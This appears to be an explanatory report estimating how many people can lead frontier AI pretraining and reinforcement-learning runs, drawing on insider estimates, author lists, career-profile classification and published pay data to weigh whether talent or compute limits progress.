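# Estimating how scarce frontier AI research talent is

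## What frontier AI research involves and what it means for talent to be scarce

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is an organisation that trains such models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. These companies compete hard for researchers, and observers often say that very few people can do the central work. Mealha's May 2026 Euronews article, *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes*, put the number able to build frontier systems at scale at "perhaps only a few hundred" and mentioned reports of nine-figure pay talks. People who make this claim rarely specify which work they mean or what would happen if the few hundred stopped doing it, and the claim can't be tested without those details.

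### From small experiments to a finished model

Frontier labs publish little about how they work, so the fullest public record comes from a smaller model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate versions of a model family built mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, an American research institute. The larger version has 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which is well short of the frontier, but the steps in building it followed a similar order to those other labs have described for much bigger models.

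Work begins with small experiments. The Olmo team developed its recipe on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and then applied it to the large one. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from Hugging Face, a company that trains open models, describes the usual method, which is to start from a design that already works, change one thing, and keep the change only if a test shows that it helps. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* describes a test of whether the company could switch to a form of attention that uses much less memory without harming performance. Attention is the mechanism by which a model relates each word to earlier ones. The company trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens (word fragments), found that the new form performed as well, and adopted it.

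The team settles the data mix in the same way, because intuition is a poor guide. Hugging Face notes, for example, that scientific preprints can make small models worse, even though they look like ideal training text. But the small models used in these experiments score at chance on hard maths and coding tests, so the team can't use their scores to tell a good data mix from a bad one. Ettinger and colleagues got round this by measuring how much probability a small model gave to the right answer, which starts to change well before the test score does.

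Pretraining comes next. In this first and largest training stage, the model learns to predict text and other data. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, which took nine and a half days on 512 GPUs (the processors that do most AI arithmetic) and another 35 days on 1,024. Shorter runs followed, first on richer maths and code material and then on long documents. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, says that training sets usually contain 5 to more than 50 trillion tokens, and that labs gather and filter ten to twenty times as much as they use.

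The model then learns from worked examples, from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning (RL), in which it attempts tasks and the training process adjusts it based on how well it did. For Olmo 3, these later stages took about nine of the 56 days. The team ran each stage several times with different settings, because the theory of this kind of training, especially RL, is not developed enough to determine the right settings in advance.

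Recent RL recipes are more complicated. GLM-5, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), had separate rounds of RL for reasoning, multi-step work with tools and general use, according to Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a newer pattern in which a lab trains many specialist models and merges them into one. When a single run mixes maths, code and tool use, improving the model at one eventually makes it worse at another. Lambert and Timbers add that specialist models are easier to divide among teams.

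Evaluation runs alongside all of this, since somebody has to choose which version of the model goes on to the next stage.

At two dollars per GPU-hour, the 56 days would have cost $2.75 million. That figure leaves out the research that produced the recipe, which accounts for most of the cost at a frontier lab. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024 on compute (computing power for training, testing and running models) for research and development, and that the final runs behind its released models took 9.6% of it. For two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These estimates are rough and cover only three companies, but at each one the final runs took less than a quarter of the spending.

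### What a research lead decides

A research lead is someone who can choose the methods for a large pretraining or RL run and take it to a working model. Before the run, the lead decides which ideas deserve research compute (the compute used for experiments) and judges which results from small experiments will hold at a hundred times the scale. During pretraining, the lead decides whether a sudden jump in the error is harmless or a sign of a bug, and whether to continue the run. Hugging Face restarted the training of SmolLM3 after a trillion tokens, out of an eventual 11 trillion. In RL training, the lead chooses the learning method, the tasks and how to grade them, and judges whether more training would improve the model. The Olmo team continued its best RL run for 21 more days after the first release and got a better model. At evaluation, the lead has to know which tests are reliable.

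Other people do most of the remaining work, and much of it is hard. Systems engineers keep thousands of GPUs running together. A page of notes on GPT-4.5 quotes Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, as saying that the company could not have trained that model on exactly the same software stack as GPT-4. Data staff collect, filter and deduplicate text. The boundaries are loose, so any head count depends on where one draws them. The Olmo 3 paper lists 67 names. Anthropic's head of training managed a team of over 40 when 80,000 Hours interviewed him in May 2024. But Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pretrain a model like Meta's Llama 3, from 2024.

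What separates a research lead from most published researchers is mainly the size of the runs they have seen. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, show why size matters so much. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing RL methods and fitted a curve to each:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the share of test problems the model solves after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the share it solved at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the method approaches. $C_{mid}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from $R_0$ to $A$, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

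Suppose two hypothetical methods both start from zero with $B = 1$. Method X has a ceiling of 0.50 and gets halfway there in 1,000 GPU-hours, while Method Y has a ceiling of 0.60 but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 hours, X leads by 0.33 to 0.24. The curves cross at 9,000 hours, and by 100,000 hours Y leads by 0.58 to 0.50. A researcher who has only 2,000 GPU-hours to test each method would therefore recommend X, even though Y performs better in large runs.

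Khatri and colleagues found that real methods can behave like this, and that a dull-looking fix, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Someone who had lost a month to that problem would know to check for it. This is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and find hard to pass on in writing. It does not stay tacit forever, though. The precision fix and the curve have now been published, and for stable methods the curve lets a researcher predict the results of a long run from its early part.

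### Four meanings of "scarce"

When people call research leads scarce, they may mean that there are few of them, that they cost a lot, that they would take a long time to replace, or that progress would suffer badly if they left. One of these can be true without the others, but people making public claims switch between them as if each implied the rest.

Head count and replacement time (how long an organisation takes to regain its former pace after losing a person or team) can rank the scarcity of skills differently. Suppose ten people in the world understand a certain piece of training software, but the manual is good enough for a competent engineer to learn the job in a month. Suppose also that a thousand people can tune a certain part of RL training, and that each needed three years of practice. The ten are a hundred times as scarce by head count, but the thousand are 36 times as scarce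 by replacement time.

Pay doesn't have to track either number. If all ten quit, and a cluster of 50,000 GPUs sits idle at two dollars per GPU-hour while newcomers spend 30 days reading the manual, the delay costs $72 million. An employer could sensibly offer each of the ten up to $7 million to stay for the month. Newspapers would report these offers as proof of rare genius, even though newcomers could learn the work in a month.

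The loss of progress is roughly the fraction by which the pace falls, multiplied by how long it stays lower. Losing the ten stops all progress for a month, so the loss is one month. Losing all of the thousand for three years sets progress back about three weeks if they account for 2% of the pace, and a year and a half if they account for half of it. Their share of the pace can't be determined from their head count or training time.

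Replacement time also depends on whether one lab or the whole field needs replacements. A lab that loses a research lead may hire another from a rival within weeks, but the rival then has a vacancy to fill. If the leads at every lab left the field at once, there would be nobody to poach, and the labs would have to train newcomers.

Most claims about the power of researchers depend on their being a chokepoint, which is a stronger condition than scarcity in any one sense. An input is a chokepoint if the work needs it, few people or firms hold it, and replacing it is slow. Whoever holds such an input can stop or delay the work by withholding it. All three conditions have to be true of the same people. The ten software specialists aren't a chokepoint because their replacements are ready in a month. The thousand tuners are too many to be a chokepoint in the ordinary sense, and if they account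 for only 2% of the pace, the work barely needs them. High pay is at best a hint that some employer believes the three conditions are met.

### Two explanations for the same shortage

According to the talent thesis, the supply of capable people limits progress. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) calls the contest between American and Chinese models "essentially a proxy competition for talent". The RL results lend the thesis some support. Khatri and colleagues found that some methods level off at a lower ceiling than others however much compute they get, so it matters which method people choose. Lambert (2026), in *RSI's human factors* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors), writes that the people guiding the work are "still a crucial bottleneck", even with today's AI tools. But he thinks the organisation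 can matter more than its best individuals. In *Lessons from Nathan Lambert*, a collection of his podcast remarks, he says that researcher skill and the organisation chart together multiply a model's quality. If that is right, a lab could depend heavily on its people and still survive losing almost any one of them.

The rival thesis is that plenty of people could become research leads, and that the shortage is a by-product of compute concentration, meaning the ownership or control of most large-scale compute by a few firms. Hugging Face calls model training "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Very few employers can pay for that kind of practice at the frontier. OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, the research group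 that published Denain and Wu's estimates. Khatri and colleagues write that dependence on large experiments "sidelines most of the academic community". On this view, the shortage would shrink if more people had access to large clusters. Epoch AI also estimates that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI, so hardware on which others could learn may already exist.

The theses that talent limits frontier AI research and that compute limits it lead to different predictions in situations that can actually occur. If able people who have never led a large training run are given a big cluster, they should struggle for years if talent is the limit, but catch up soon if compute is. Both theses could be right over different periods. Experienced leads might be irreplaceable for six months but fairly easy to replace over five years, because newcomers with access to compute need a few years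 to learn.

The relevant time span depends on who is asking. Researchers weighing their bargaining power care about the next few months. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report from November, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to release their most capable models or even to train new ones. A joint refusal would delay the next model if the work can't go on without those staff, but otherwise their employers could wait them out. A firm, by contrast, has to decide whether to spend its next billion dollars on keeping people or on buying GPUs.

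Governments need a long-term estimate of scarcity to choose between policies. Visa rules matter more if talent is the limit, and export controls on chips matter more if compute is. Scarcity also matters to anyone who hopes that a few experts could act as a check on the companies that own the computing hardware. The experts could do this only if they are hard to replace and some of them work outside those companies. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that the labs are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

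Head counts, pay and moves between employers can help show how scarce the talent is. So can the time rivals take to catch up and what happens after researchers leave. The remaining evidence consists of estimates of how far compute can replace researchers, the record of people who gained or lacked access to compute, and the growing share of research that AI systems do.

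## Counting the people who can lead pretraining and reinforcement-learning work

Nobody keeps a register of research leads, so people have estimated their number by asking insiders, going through the author lists on technical reports, or sorting career profiles with software. Each method requires deciding who counts, and changing the definition can move the estimate from a few dozen to many thousands.

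### Asking insiders

Most figures in the press come from someone who hires AI researchers. The "couple hundred" that still circulates comes from Naveen Rao, then head of generative AI at Databricks, an American data company. *‘Craziest talent war I’ve ever seen’* (Sloan, 2024) reported that Rao had told the Wall Street Journal there might be only a couple hundred people in the world with high-level experience of training large language models. In December 2024, the interviewer in The Verge's *The AI talent wars are just getting started* asked Rao whether the number of researchers who could build a new frontier model was below 1,000, and he agreed. The two answers are compatible, but the interviewer supplied the 1,000 figure, and read separately the answers suggest very different levels of scarcity.

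Rao also distinguished researchers from the infrastructure staff who get a model to run at scale. He thought the supply of infrastructure staff was growing, while top researchers remained as hard to find as LeBron James. His best example of one person's value was a GPU programmer at OpenAI whose code, he estimated, had saved $4 billion, but a strict count of researchers might leave this programmer out.

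For a May 2025 story carried by the Gulf Times, Reuters spoke to a dozen people who had been involved in recruiting AI researchers. Eight sources estimated that the elite, meaning individual contributors ("ICs") whose work could determine whether a model succeeds or fails, numbered anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. The top of that range is some thirty times the bottom, too wide a gap to come from miscounting the same group, so the sources must have used different cutoffs for who belongs in it.

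Mealha gave no source or method for the "few hundred" in the Euronews article. The five people the article profiles include Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Alexandr Wang, who founded a data-labelling company. Mealha attributes the value of a third, Mira Murati, to her ability to attract researchers. Running a lab, founding a company and attracting researchers are good reasons to want someone, but they don't show whether that person could choose the methods for a pretraining run.

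Numbers like these also get repeated until they look like a consensus. Blaze Media's 2026 opinion piece *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* quotes Rao's estimate of a couple hundred as a current figure, about two years after Rao gave it. Someone who found the number in both places might think it had been confirmed.

The most specific insider figure comes from China. York, a headhunter, told the outlet 36Kr that "just those 200" people in the whole country could lead large-scale pretraining. The remark appears in *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article on the hiring frenzy from the financial news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn). A member of ByteDance's personnel staff told the same reporters that the company had drawn up a target list of a few hundred core researchers in 2024. ByteDance made that list to guide its own spending on hiring.

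York's estimate that 200 people in China can lead a big pretraining run is hard to reconcile with Rao's estimate of a couple hundred worldwide, since together they would leave almost nobody in the United States. Two years of growth might explain some of the gap. York may also be using a lower standard, or Rao may have been thinking only of people he could imagine hiring.

Most of these sources had something to gain from a low estimate. Headhunters earn their fees by finding people clients can't find themselves. Rao was closely involved in recruiting for Databricks, which was then raising $10 billion, almost all of it to let employees sell shares. A company can justify such a sale more easily if its staff are nearly irreplaceable.

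Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has had reasons to describe research talent as both scarce and plentiful. In late 2023 he tweeted admiringly about "10,000x" researchers, those ten thousand times as effective as the average. By August 2025 Meta was making his staff enormous offers, and *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) reported that he now thought there were "probably many thousands of people that we could find", and tens or hundreds of thousands in the world capable of the work. An employer whose staff are being courted has a reason to say that there are plenty more. But Altman was also answering a different question from York, who was counting people who could take charge of a large run now. Altman was guessing how many could make the discoveries if someone found them and gave them the chance.

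### Reading author lists

An author list at least names people, so anyone can check it. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released the R1 model in January 2025, names its contributors in unusual detail, and the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, has studied them twice. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) listed every author on the company's first five papers and used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace their employers and universities over time. They found 223 authors and could review 211 of them. In June 2026, the Hoover Institution extended the work to seven papers, which raised the number of authors to 356.

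Most of these people were not leads. DeepSeek's V3 paper has 197 authors, of whom 148 worked in research and engineering, 30 labelled data, 17 handled business and compliance, and two had mixed roles. DeepSeek also became more generous with authorship over time. It named 86 authors on its first paper and separately thanked another 53 people, most of them data annotators. Forty of those 53 later became authors on at least one other paper. Part of the growth in the author pool therefore reflects this change in crediting rather than growth in research talent.

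Zegart and Johnston offer two ways to find the smaller group inside the list. One is to count the people who appeared on all five of the early papers. There were 31, whom they call the Key Team. The other is to use DeepSeek's own labels. The company marked four of 39 people as core contributors on a coding model in June 2024, and 18 of 194 on R1, about a tenth in each case.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 with large-scale RL, so R1's 18 core contributors are probably the closest thing in any public document to a list of one company's RL leads. But nobody outside DeepSeek knows what a person had to do to be named a core contributor. The Hoover study's text names four Key Team members as core contributors to R1, but its table of the 31 marks only one of those four.

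Appearing on every paper is a poor measure of leadership. One of the 31, Yanhong Xu, worked partly on data annotation. The group also excludes anyone who joined after the first paper, even someone who later runs the company's largest training job. The Hoover Institution still finds 31 people on all seven papers. Anyone on all seven was also on the first five, so these should be the same 31 people if the names were matched consistently. That is remarkable continuity for a company whose rivals are trying to poach its staff, although an author list doesn't show whether someone still works there.

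Career histories matter for head counts because they show how many of these people an American recruiter would never have met. Of the 271 authors with known affiliations in 2026, 145 (53.5 percent), including ten of the Key Team, had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions. The share was 55.2 percent a year earlier. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. A longer stay in the United States did not make people more likely to remain; most of the thirteen who had spent five years or more there had also gone back. In the 2025 data, 31 of the 49 authors with any American affiliation had held it for just one year.

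These career histories contain errors that probably understate the share of researchers with wholly Chinese careers. The American institutions linked to DeepSeek's authors in 2025 included Boston Children's Hospital, Pfizer and a fuel-cell manufacturer. The catalogue probably merged some authors with other scientists of the same name, though a few may have worked at such places. Such a mistake gives a foreign career to somebody who never left China, so if it happened often, the true share is above 53.5 percent.

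So at least some people learned to build a near-frontier model without working at an American lab. A worldwide estimate based on who is known in San Francisco will leave them out. Their existence is also evidence against the strongest form of the talent thesis, which holds that only a few people at a few American companies have the know-how.

Contributor lists elsewhere are similarly long but usually less informative. Zegart and Johnston counted 265 authors on the document OpenAI published with its o1 model. The Olmo 3 paper, from a much smaller effort, has 67. TeamDay's *Inside Gemini 3*, a summary of a podcast interview with the person leading the model's pretraining, gives a figure of about 200 researchers for Google's Gemini 3. If a tenth of each group were core contributors, as at DeepSeek, OpenAI would have had about 26 on o1, Google about 20 on Gemini 3 and the Olmo team six or seven.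 These results aren't absurd, though there is no strong reason to expect the same ratio everywhere.

Author lists overcount leads because they include everyone who helped. They also miss some leads. Someone who ran a failed training job, or whose results the company never released, may not appear on any list, even though people learn a great deal from failed runs. Some labs publish no breakdown of roles, and a company's published list won't include a lead it has since hired from elsewhere.

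### Classifying career profiles

A search of career profiles can find people whom no recruiter knows and who have never written a famous paper. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt in *How much technical talent is there?* (2026), which examined whether consulting firms had unused talent for AI safety research. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that seemed to offer machine-learning consulting. Those firms had about 3.27 million employees on LinkedIn.

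Schons and colleagues set a bar far below that of a research lead. They looked for people who could build and train a model like GPT-2 (OpenAI's 2019 model) from scratch, turn a written method into working code, and find out why a training run had gone wrong. Two reviewers labelled 585 profiles by hand and marked 153 people as experts. The team used these profiles to measure the errors of three keyword filters and three language models, then combined all six into a single statistical estimate of 1,121 experts, with an 80 percent interval from 252 to 3,165.

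In the hand-labelled set, the combined method had a sensitivity of 0.79, meaning that it caught 79 percent of the real experts. Its specificity was 0.926, so it wrongly flagged 7.4 percent of everyone else. Among 3.27 million people, that would produce about 242,000 false positives. If these firms had 1,121 real experts, a simple search with the same error rates would find 886 of them, and fewer than one flagged profile in 250 would belong to a real expert.

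The way out is to begin with an assumption about how common experts are, known as a prior, and to discount each flag accordingly. If a share $p$ of a firm's staff are experts, the chance that a flagged person is one of them is

$$P(\text{expert} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{0.79\,p}{0.79\,p + 0.074\,(1-p)}$$

Schons and colleagues assumed an average of 10 percent for consultancies with fewer than 100 staff and 0.1 percent for those with more than 10,000. With these values, a flagged employee at a small firm has a 54 percent chance of being an expert. At a giant firm, somebody with an identical profile has a chance of about 1 percent. (The real model weighs the pattern of all six signals, so this is a simplification, but it works on the same principle.)

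The overall estimate therefore depends heavily on what the team assumed about giant firms, which employ at least 2.9 million of the 3.27 million people. The assumed average of 0.1 percent implies about 2,900 experts at these firms. After accounting for the evidence, the team estimated 401, with an interval from 57 to 1,474. But for many of the largest firms, it had no usable language-model ratings of individual staff. It simulated the ratings from total keyword hits, then halved the results because simulated figures had been too high elsewhere.

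The prior alone can produce an estimate above zero. None of the six signals identified anyone at Supply Solutions, a Brazilian company with 47,000 staff, but the model's estimate was still three experts.

The figure of 242,000 follows from the measured specificity, but the filters did much better on real firms. The most selective of the three keyword filters wrongly flagged 8 of the 432 non-experts in the test set. At that rate, it would have flagged nearly 12,000 of Tata Consultancy Services' 640,000 employees, but it flagged only 305. Most people at a company like Tata work nowhere near machine learning, so they are easier to rule out than the people in the test set. This makes the estimate more believable than it would be based on the measured specificity alone, but it also means that an error rate measured on 585 profiles doesn't transfer well to millions of others.

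The method failed badly when Schons and colleagues tried it on AI companies. It estimated that Anthropic had nine experts among its 2,000 staff, with an interval from 1 to 26, although Anthropic's head of training alone had managed more than 40 people in 2024. At Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, the keyword filters flagged between 12 and 22 of 67 employees, but the final estimate was zero.

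Schons and colleagues attribute the Anthropic result to missing ratings and to priors designed for consultancies. That explanation is correct but incomplete, since the team did have language-model ratings for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The three models accepted between 397 and 845 people at OpenAI, but the combined method reduced this to 96 out of 6,500. At Google DeepMind, which also had 6,500 staff, the method counted 237. Assuming that about 1 percent of staff at a firm of this size are experts may be reasonable for a consultancy, but it can't be right for a company whose business is training models.

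Several of the 403 "consultancies" in the sample train large models of their own. Three of them, Yandex, Cohere and Mistral AI, account for about 132 of the 1,121 experts, so the headline figure overstates the idle talent in the consulting sector.

Profiles are also least informative about the people hardest to hire. Another headhunter told 36Kr that a recruitment site will turn up thousands of ordinary programmers but often fewer than ten people who work on large models. Schons and colleagues instructed the language models to reject anyone who optimised hardware for machine learning without designing models. That rule could exclude Rao's $4 billion GPU programmer.

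The most useful part of the study may be the small practical test that ran alongside it. The team contacted 97 companies, received 20 applications and invited eight firms to a three-day trial. Each firm had to implement a method for making a model forget specific knowledge and integrate it into an existing codebase. Three firms scored above 90 percent, two earned conditional recommendations and three failed. Eight firms that chose to apply can't represent a whole industry, but the trial shows that some people outside the well-known labs can do demanding research engineering.

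It also showed that even very competent firms wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior researcher, to decide what they should aim for and own the direction of the research. Deciding what to try is much of a research lead's job. Schons and colleagues found people who could do excellent work under a lead, so their estimate shouldn't be added to a count of leads.

### Multiplying organisations by leads

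A rough estimate is the number of organisations that carry out large training runs multiplied by the average number of leads at each. Neither number is known exactly, but each is easier to argue about than a total recalled from memory.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) tracks the computing power of what it calls the largest frontier developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's superintelligence lab and SpaceXAI. A strict count of organisations includes only these five. A middle count of 20 adds the dozen or so Chinese firms that still pretrain large models and perhaps three others, such as Mistral AI in France. The high count of 40 is a guess, which assumes that start-ups, national projects and smaller teams inside big technology companies double the middle count.

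A low estimate of the number of leads at each lab is ten. An employee of a big Chinese technology company told 36Kr that the company had identified the ten most important people at a competitor and tried to get them all to leave, by hiring them or encouraging them to start companies. A middle estimate is 18, the number of core contributors to R1, and a high one is 31, the size of DeepSeek's Key Team.

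| Case | Organisations | Leads in each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Middle | 20 | 18 | 360 |
| High | 40 | 31 | 1,240 |

York's figure of 200 people, spread over a dozen Chinese firms, comes to about 17 each, which is close to the 18 in the middle case. A headhunter also told 36Kr that each large Chinese firm had 10 to 20 researchers famous enough for the whole industry to notice if they moved.

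The agreement is encouraging but partly luck, because York was counting people who could lead pretraining, whereas R1's core contributors worked on a project that was mostly RL. If entirely different people did the two jobs at every organisation, the middle case would double to 720. The two groups probably overlap a good deal, so the total for both jobs would be between 360 and 720.

The leads also wouldn't be evenly spread across firms. ByteDance's model division, Seed, lost nearly 70 of its core technical staff in a year, according to 华尔街见闻. That is about four times the average of 17 leads per Chinese firm, and more than a third of York's national total. Either Seed had far more leads than most of its rivals or, more likely, many of the 70 were strong engineers whom York wouldn't have counted. One employee said that Seed deliberately kept two teams of similar ability in its most important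 areas, so that one could carry on if a rival hired the other away. If so, Seed had more people qualified to lead training runs than it had runs for them to lead.

The low and high totals are also close to the range sources gave Reuters, from a few dozen to about a thousand. This shouldn't add much confidence, because some of those sources may have done the same multiplication.

Most of the difference between the low and high estimates comes from how many organisations are counted. From the low case to the high case, the number of leads in each organisation grows about threefold, while the number of organisations grows eightfold. Which organisations belong on the list depends largely on who can afford a big training run. We would expect a low head count under both the talent thesis and the compute thesis, so counting people can't decide between them.

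### Tens, hundreds or thousands

The count is in the tens if it covers only the people with the final say over methods at the five largest developers. It is also in the tens if "elite" means the few people at the top of each lab whom everybody in the industry can name. The stories about private jets and personal calls from chief executives are about this group.

The count rises to the hundreds if it covers every research lead at about 20 organisations. York's 200 for China, the middle estimate of 360 for the world and ByteDance's target list all fit this definition. Mealha's "few hundred" is therefore about right for research leads, but much too low for everyone frontier labs need, since 20 organisations with 200 contributors each would already employ 4,000.

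The count depends as much on the size of the run as on what "lead" means. Building GPT-4 the first time took hundreds of people and almost all of OpenAI's effort, Altman recalled in a conversation covered in Windows Central's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is no longer "compute-constrained"*. By the time the company had finished GPT-4.5, Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of that model's pretraining, thought five to ten people could rebuild GPT-4. Many more people can now lead a run that was at the frontier in 2023 than could do so then. A count of people able to build "a frontier model" therefore goes out of date as the frontier moves.

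The number of people who could train a small language model from scratch and then work usefully under a good lead is in the thousands. Schons and colleagues estimated about 1,100 at the 403 firms they studied, and the frontier labs must employ many more. Broader counts include the 20,900 AI staff tracked by the data firm Zeki and a count of 25,677 authors at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. An employer couldn't use either list to identify who could run a large training job.

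Counts of people already in AI jobs also miss those who could move into them. For this reason, the White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* classified degrees instead of occupations. American universities awarded 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022 and 1,484 in computer science, and the council thought many of the computer science graduates could do AI work. The report noted that OpenAI had even hired researchers straight from high school. Sébastien Bubeck, who left Microsoft for OpenAI, told Reuters that his team included extraordinarily talented mathematicians who would never have entered the field if it had been moving more slowly.

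## Reading pay as evidence of scarcity

High pay can suggest scarcity, because an employer that offers a researcher $100 million has presumably looked for somebody cheaper first, and the people who know the field best are spending their money on that judgement. But a company might make the same offer because it has an enormous compute budget or wants to weaken a competitor, and many published figures don't show how much a person actually received.

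### Company accounts, leaks and headhunters' figures

The best figures come from Anthropic, which had to publish its finances to offer shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and added results for July to September a week later. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reported from the update that the average employee cost $106,920 a month, or almost $1.3 million a year. At that rate, the quarter's $1.7 billion covers about 5,300 employees. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, notes that the interim results are unaudited.

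Revenue per employee, another published ratio, offers a check on the headcount. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, puts it at $6.6 million. If that figure uses revenue for the twelve months to September, it also implies about 5,300 people. If it uses the twelve months to June, the last period the October filing covered in full, it implies only 3,000, which wouldn't fit the monthly average.

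Average pay depends a good deal on whether the $1.7 billion includes stock. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile of the company for investors, gives an operating margin of 15 percent for the quarter, leaving out stock pay and about $2 billion in charges for matching donations. With those costs included, Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. The gap between the two results is about $3.1 billion, so stock pay can't have been much more than $1.1 billion. If the $1.7 billion includes stock, cash pay and benefits averaged at least about $38,000 a month per employee. If it excludes stock, the average employee may have cost as much as $176,000 a month with stock added.

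Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, nearly six times its staff bill, but much of this compute served customers. The clearest comparison for research alone comes from the two Chinese companies that listed in January 2026. Epoch AI found in their documents that MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on research compute in the first nine months of 2025, while Z.ai spent $72 million and $183 million in the first half of that year. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, but could not separate staff from other costs, which together came to $2.9 billion.

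Most of the famous pay figures come from leaks about Meta, which began hiring for a new superintelligence lab in July 2025. According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Meta offered packages worth as much as $300 million over four years. Some included large cash bonuses and compensation for shares that recruits would forfeit by leaving their employers. Ruoming Pang, who oversaw AI models at Apple, received a package of hundreds of millions of dollars over several years, which Apple declined to match. Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, turned down a package that included bonuses worth $1.5 billion, then joined Meta a few months later.

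The best-known and most disputed figure is the signing bonus of up to $100 million that Meta was reported to be offering. Ning Mingliang (2026) describes three responses to the reports in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Sam Altman confirmed that Meta was making offers. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value companies create. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the number added together different kinds of compensation. All three could be right, since a package worth $100 million over four years comes to $25 million a year, and only part of that need be a signing bonus.

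OpenAI responded by offering more stock than its competitors, letting new employees take ownership of their shares sooner, and paying retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million. In October 2025 it let staff sell shares. More than 600 people sold about $6.6 billion worth, according to Ning, or an average of roughly $11 million each. Seventy-five of them reached the $30 million limit, so about an eighth of the sellers received a third of the money. The shares had built up over several years, so the sale is a poor measure of annual pay.

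The pay figures for China come mainly from headhunters and anonymous employees. 华尔街见闻 describes a pyramid of pay, shown here with dollar amounts converted at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Group | Pay in yuan | Pay in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in each company's model team | Over 100 million a year | Over $14 million |
| Ten to 20 stars at each large company | Over 10 million a year | Over $1.4 million |
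| Top new graduates, dozens at each company | 5 million or more a year | $710,000 or more |
| Ordinary model researchers, the largest group | 2–3 million a year | $290,000–430,000 |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000–6,000 a day | $710–860 a day |

One doctoral candidate said a 6 million yuan offer from ByteDance combined cash, a bonus, company options and a special class of shares for AI staff. Ning repeats similar figures for new graduates, including an 8 million yuan offer from the retailer JD.com, but warns that the companies haven't confirmed them.

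Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts junior researchers' pay at $100,000 to $200,000 a year at DeepSeek and roughly $350,000 at OpenAI and Anthropic. It finds about a twofold gap after adjusting for purchasing power. Being in China can't fully explain the gap, since ordinary researchers at the big Chinese companies seem to earn about as much as the American juniors. But the two sets of figures come from different sources, and "ordinary" researchers may have more experience than "junior" ones.

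### Why high pay need not mean few people

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) showed how a small advantage in talent can produce an enormous advantage in income. This requires that several mediocre performers be a poor substitute for one excellent performer, and that the excellent one be able to serve a huge market at little extra cost. Someone who can buy a recording by the best tenor has little reason to buy one by the tenth best, even if the difference is barely audible. Rosen mentioned an informed estimate that the United States had about 200 full-time comedians. Many other Americans were funny, but television allowed a few people to entertain the whole country.

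A training method is like a recording in that once a researcher has worked it out, a lab can use it on a hundred GPUs or a hundred thousand.

*Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (Xavier Gabaix and Augustin Landier, 2008) models companies of different sizes competing for managers of different ability. In the model, the most able manager ends up at the largest company, because a given percentage improvement is worth most there, so pay rises with company size. For a research lead, the equivalent of company size is the compute budget they direct.

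Take two labs with yearly compute budgets $S_1$ and $S_2$, where the first is larger, and two researchers, A and B. Researcher A raises the value of the compute by a fraction $g_A$, and B by a smaller fraction $g_B$. If their pay is $w_A$ and $w_B$, competition keeps the difference within these limits:

$$(g_A-g_B)\,S_2 \;\le\; w_A-w_B \;\le\; (g_A-g_B)\,S_1$$

If A's premium fell below the lower limit, the smaller lab would hire A. If it rose above the upper limit, the larger lab would hire B instead.

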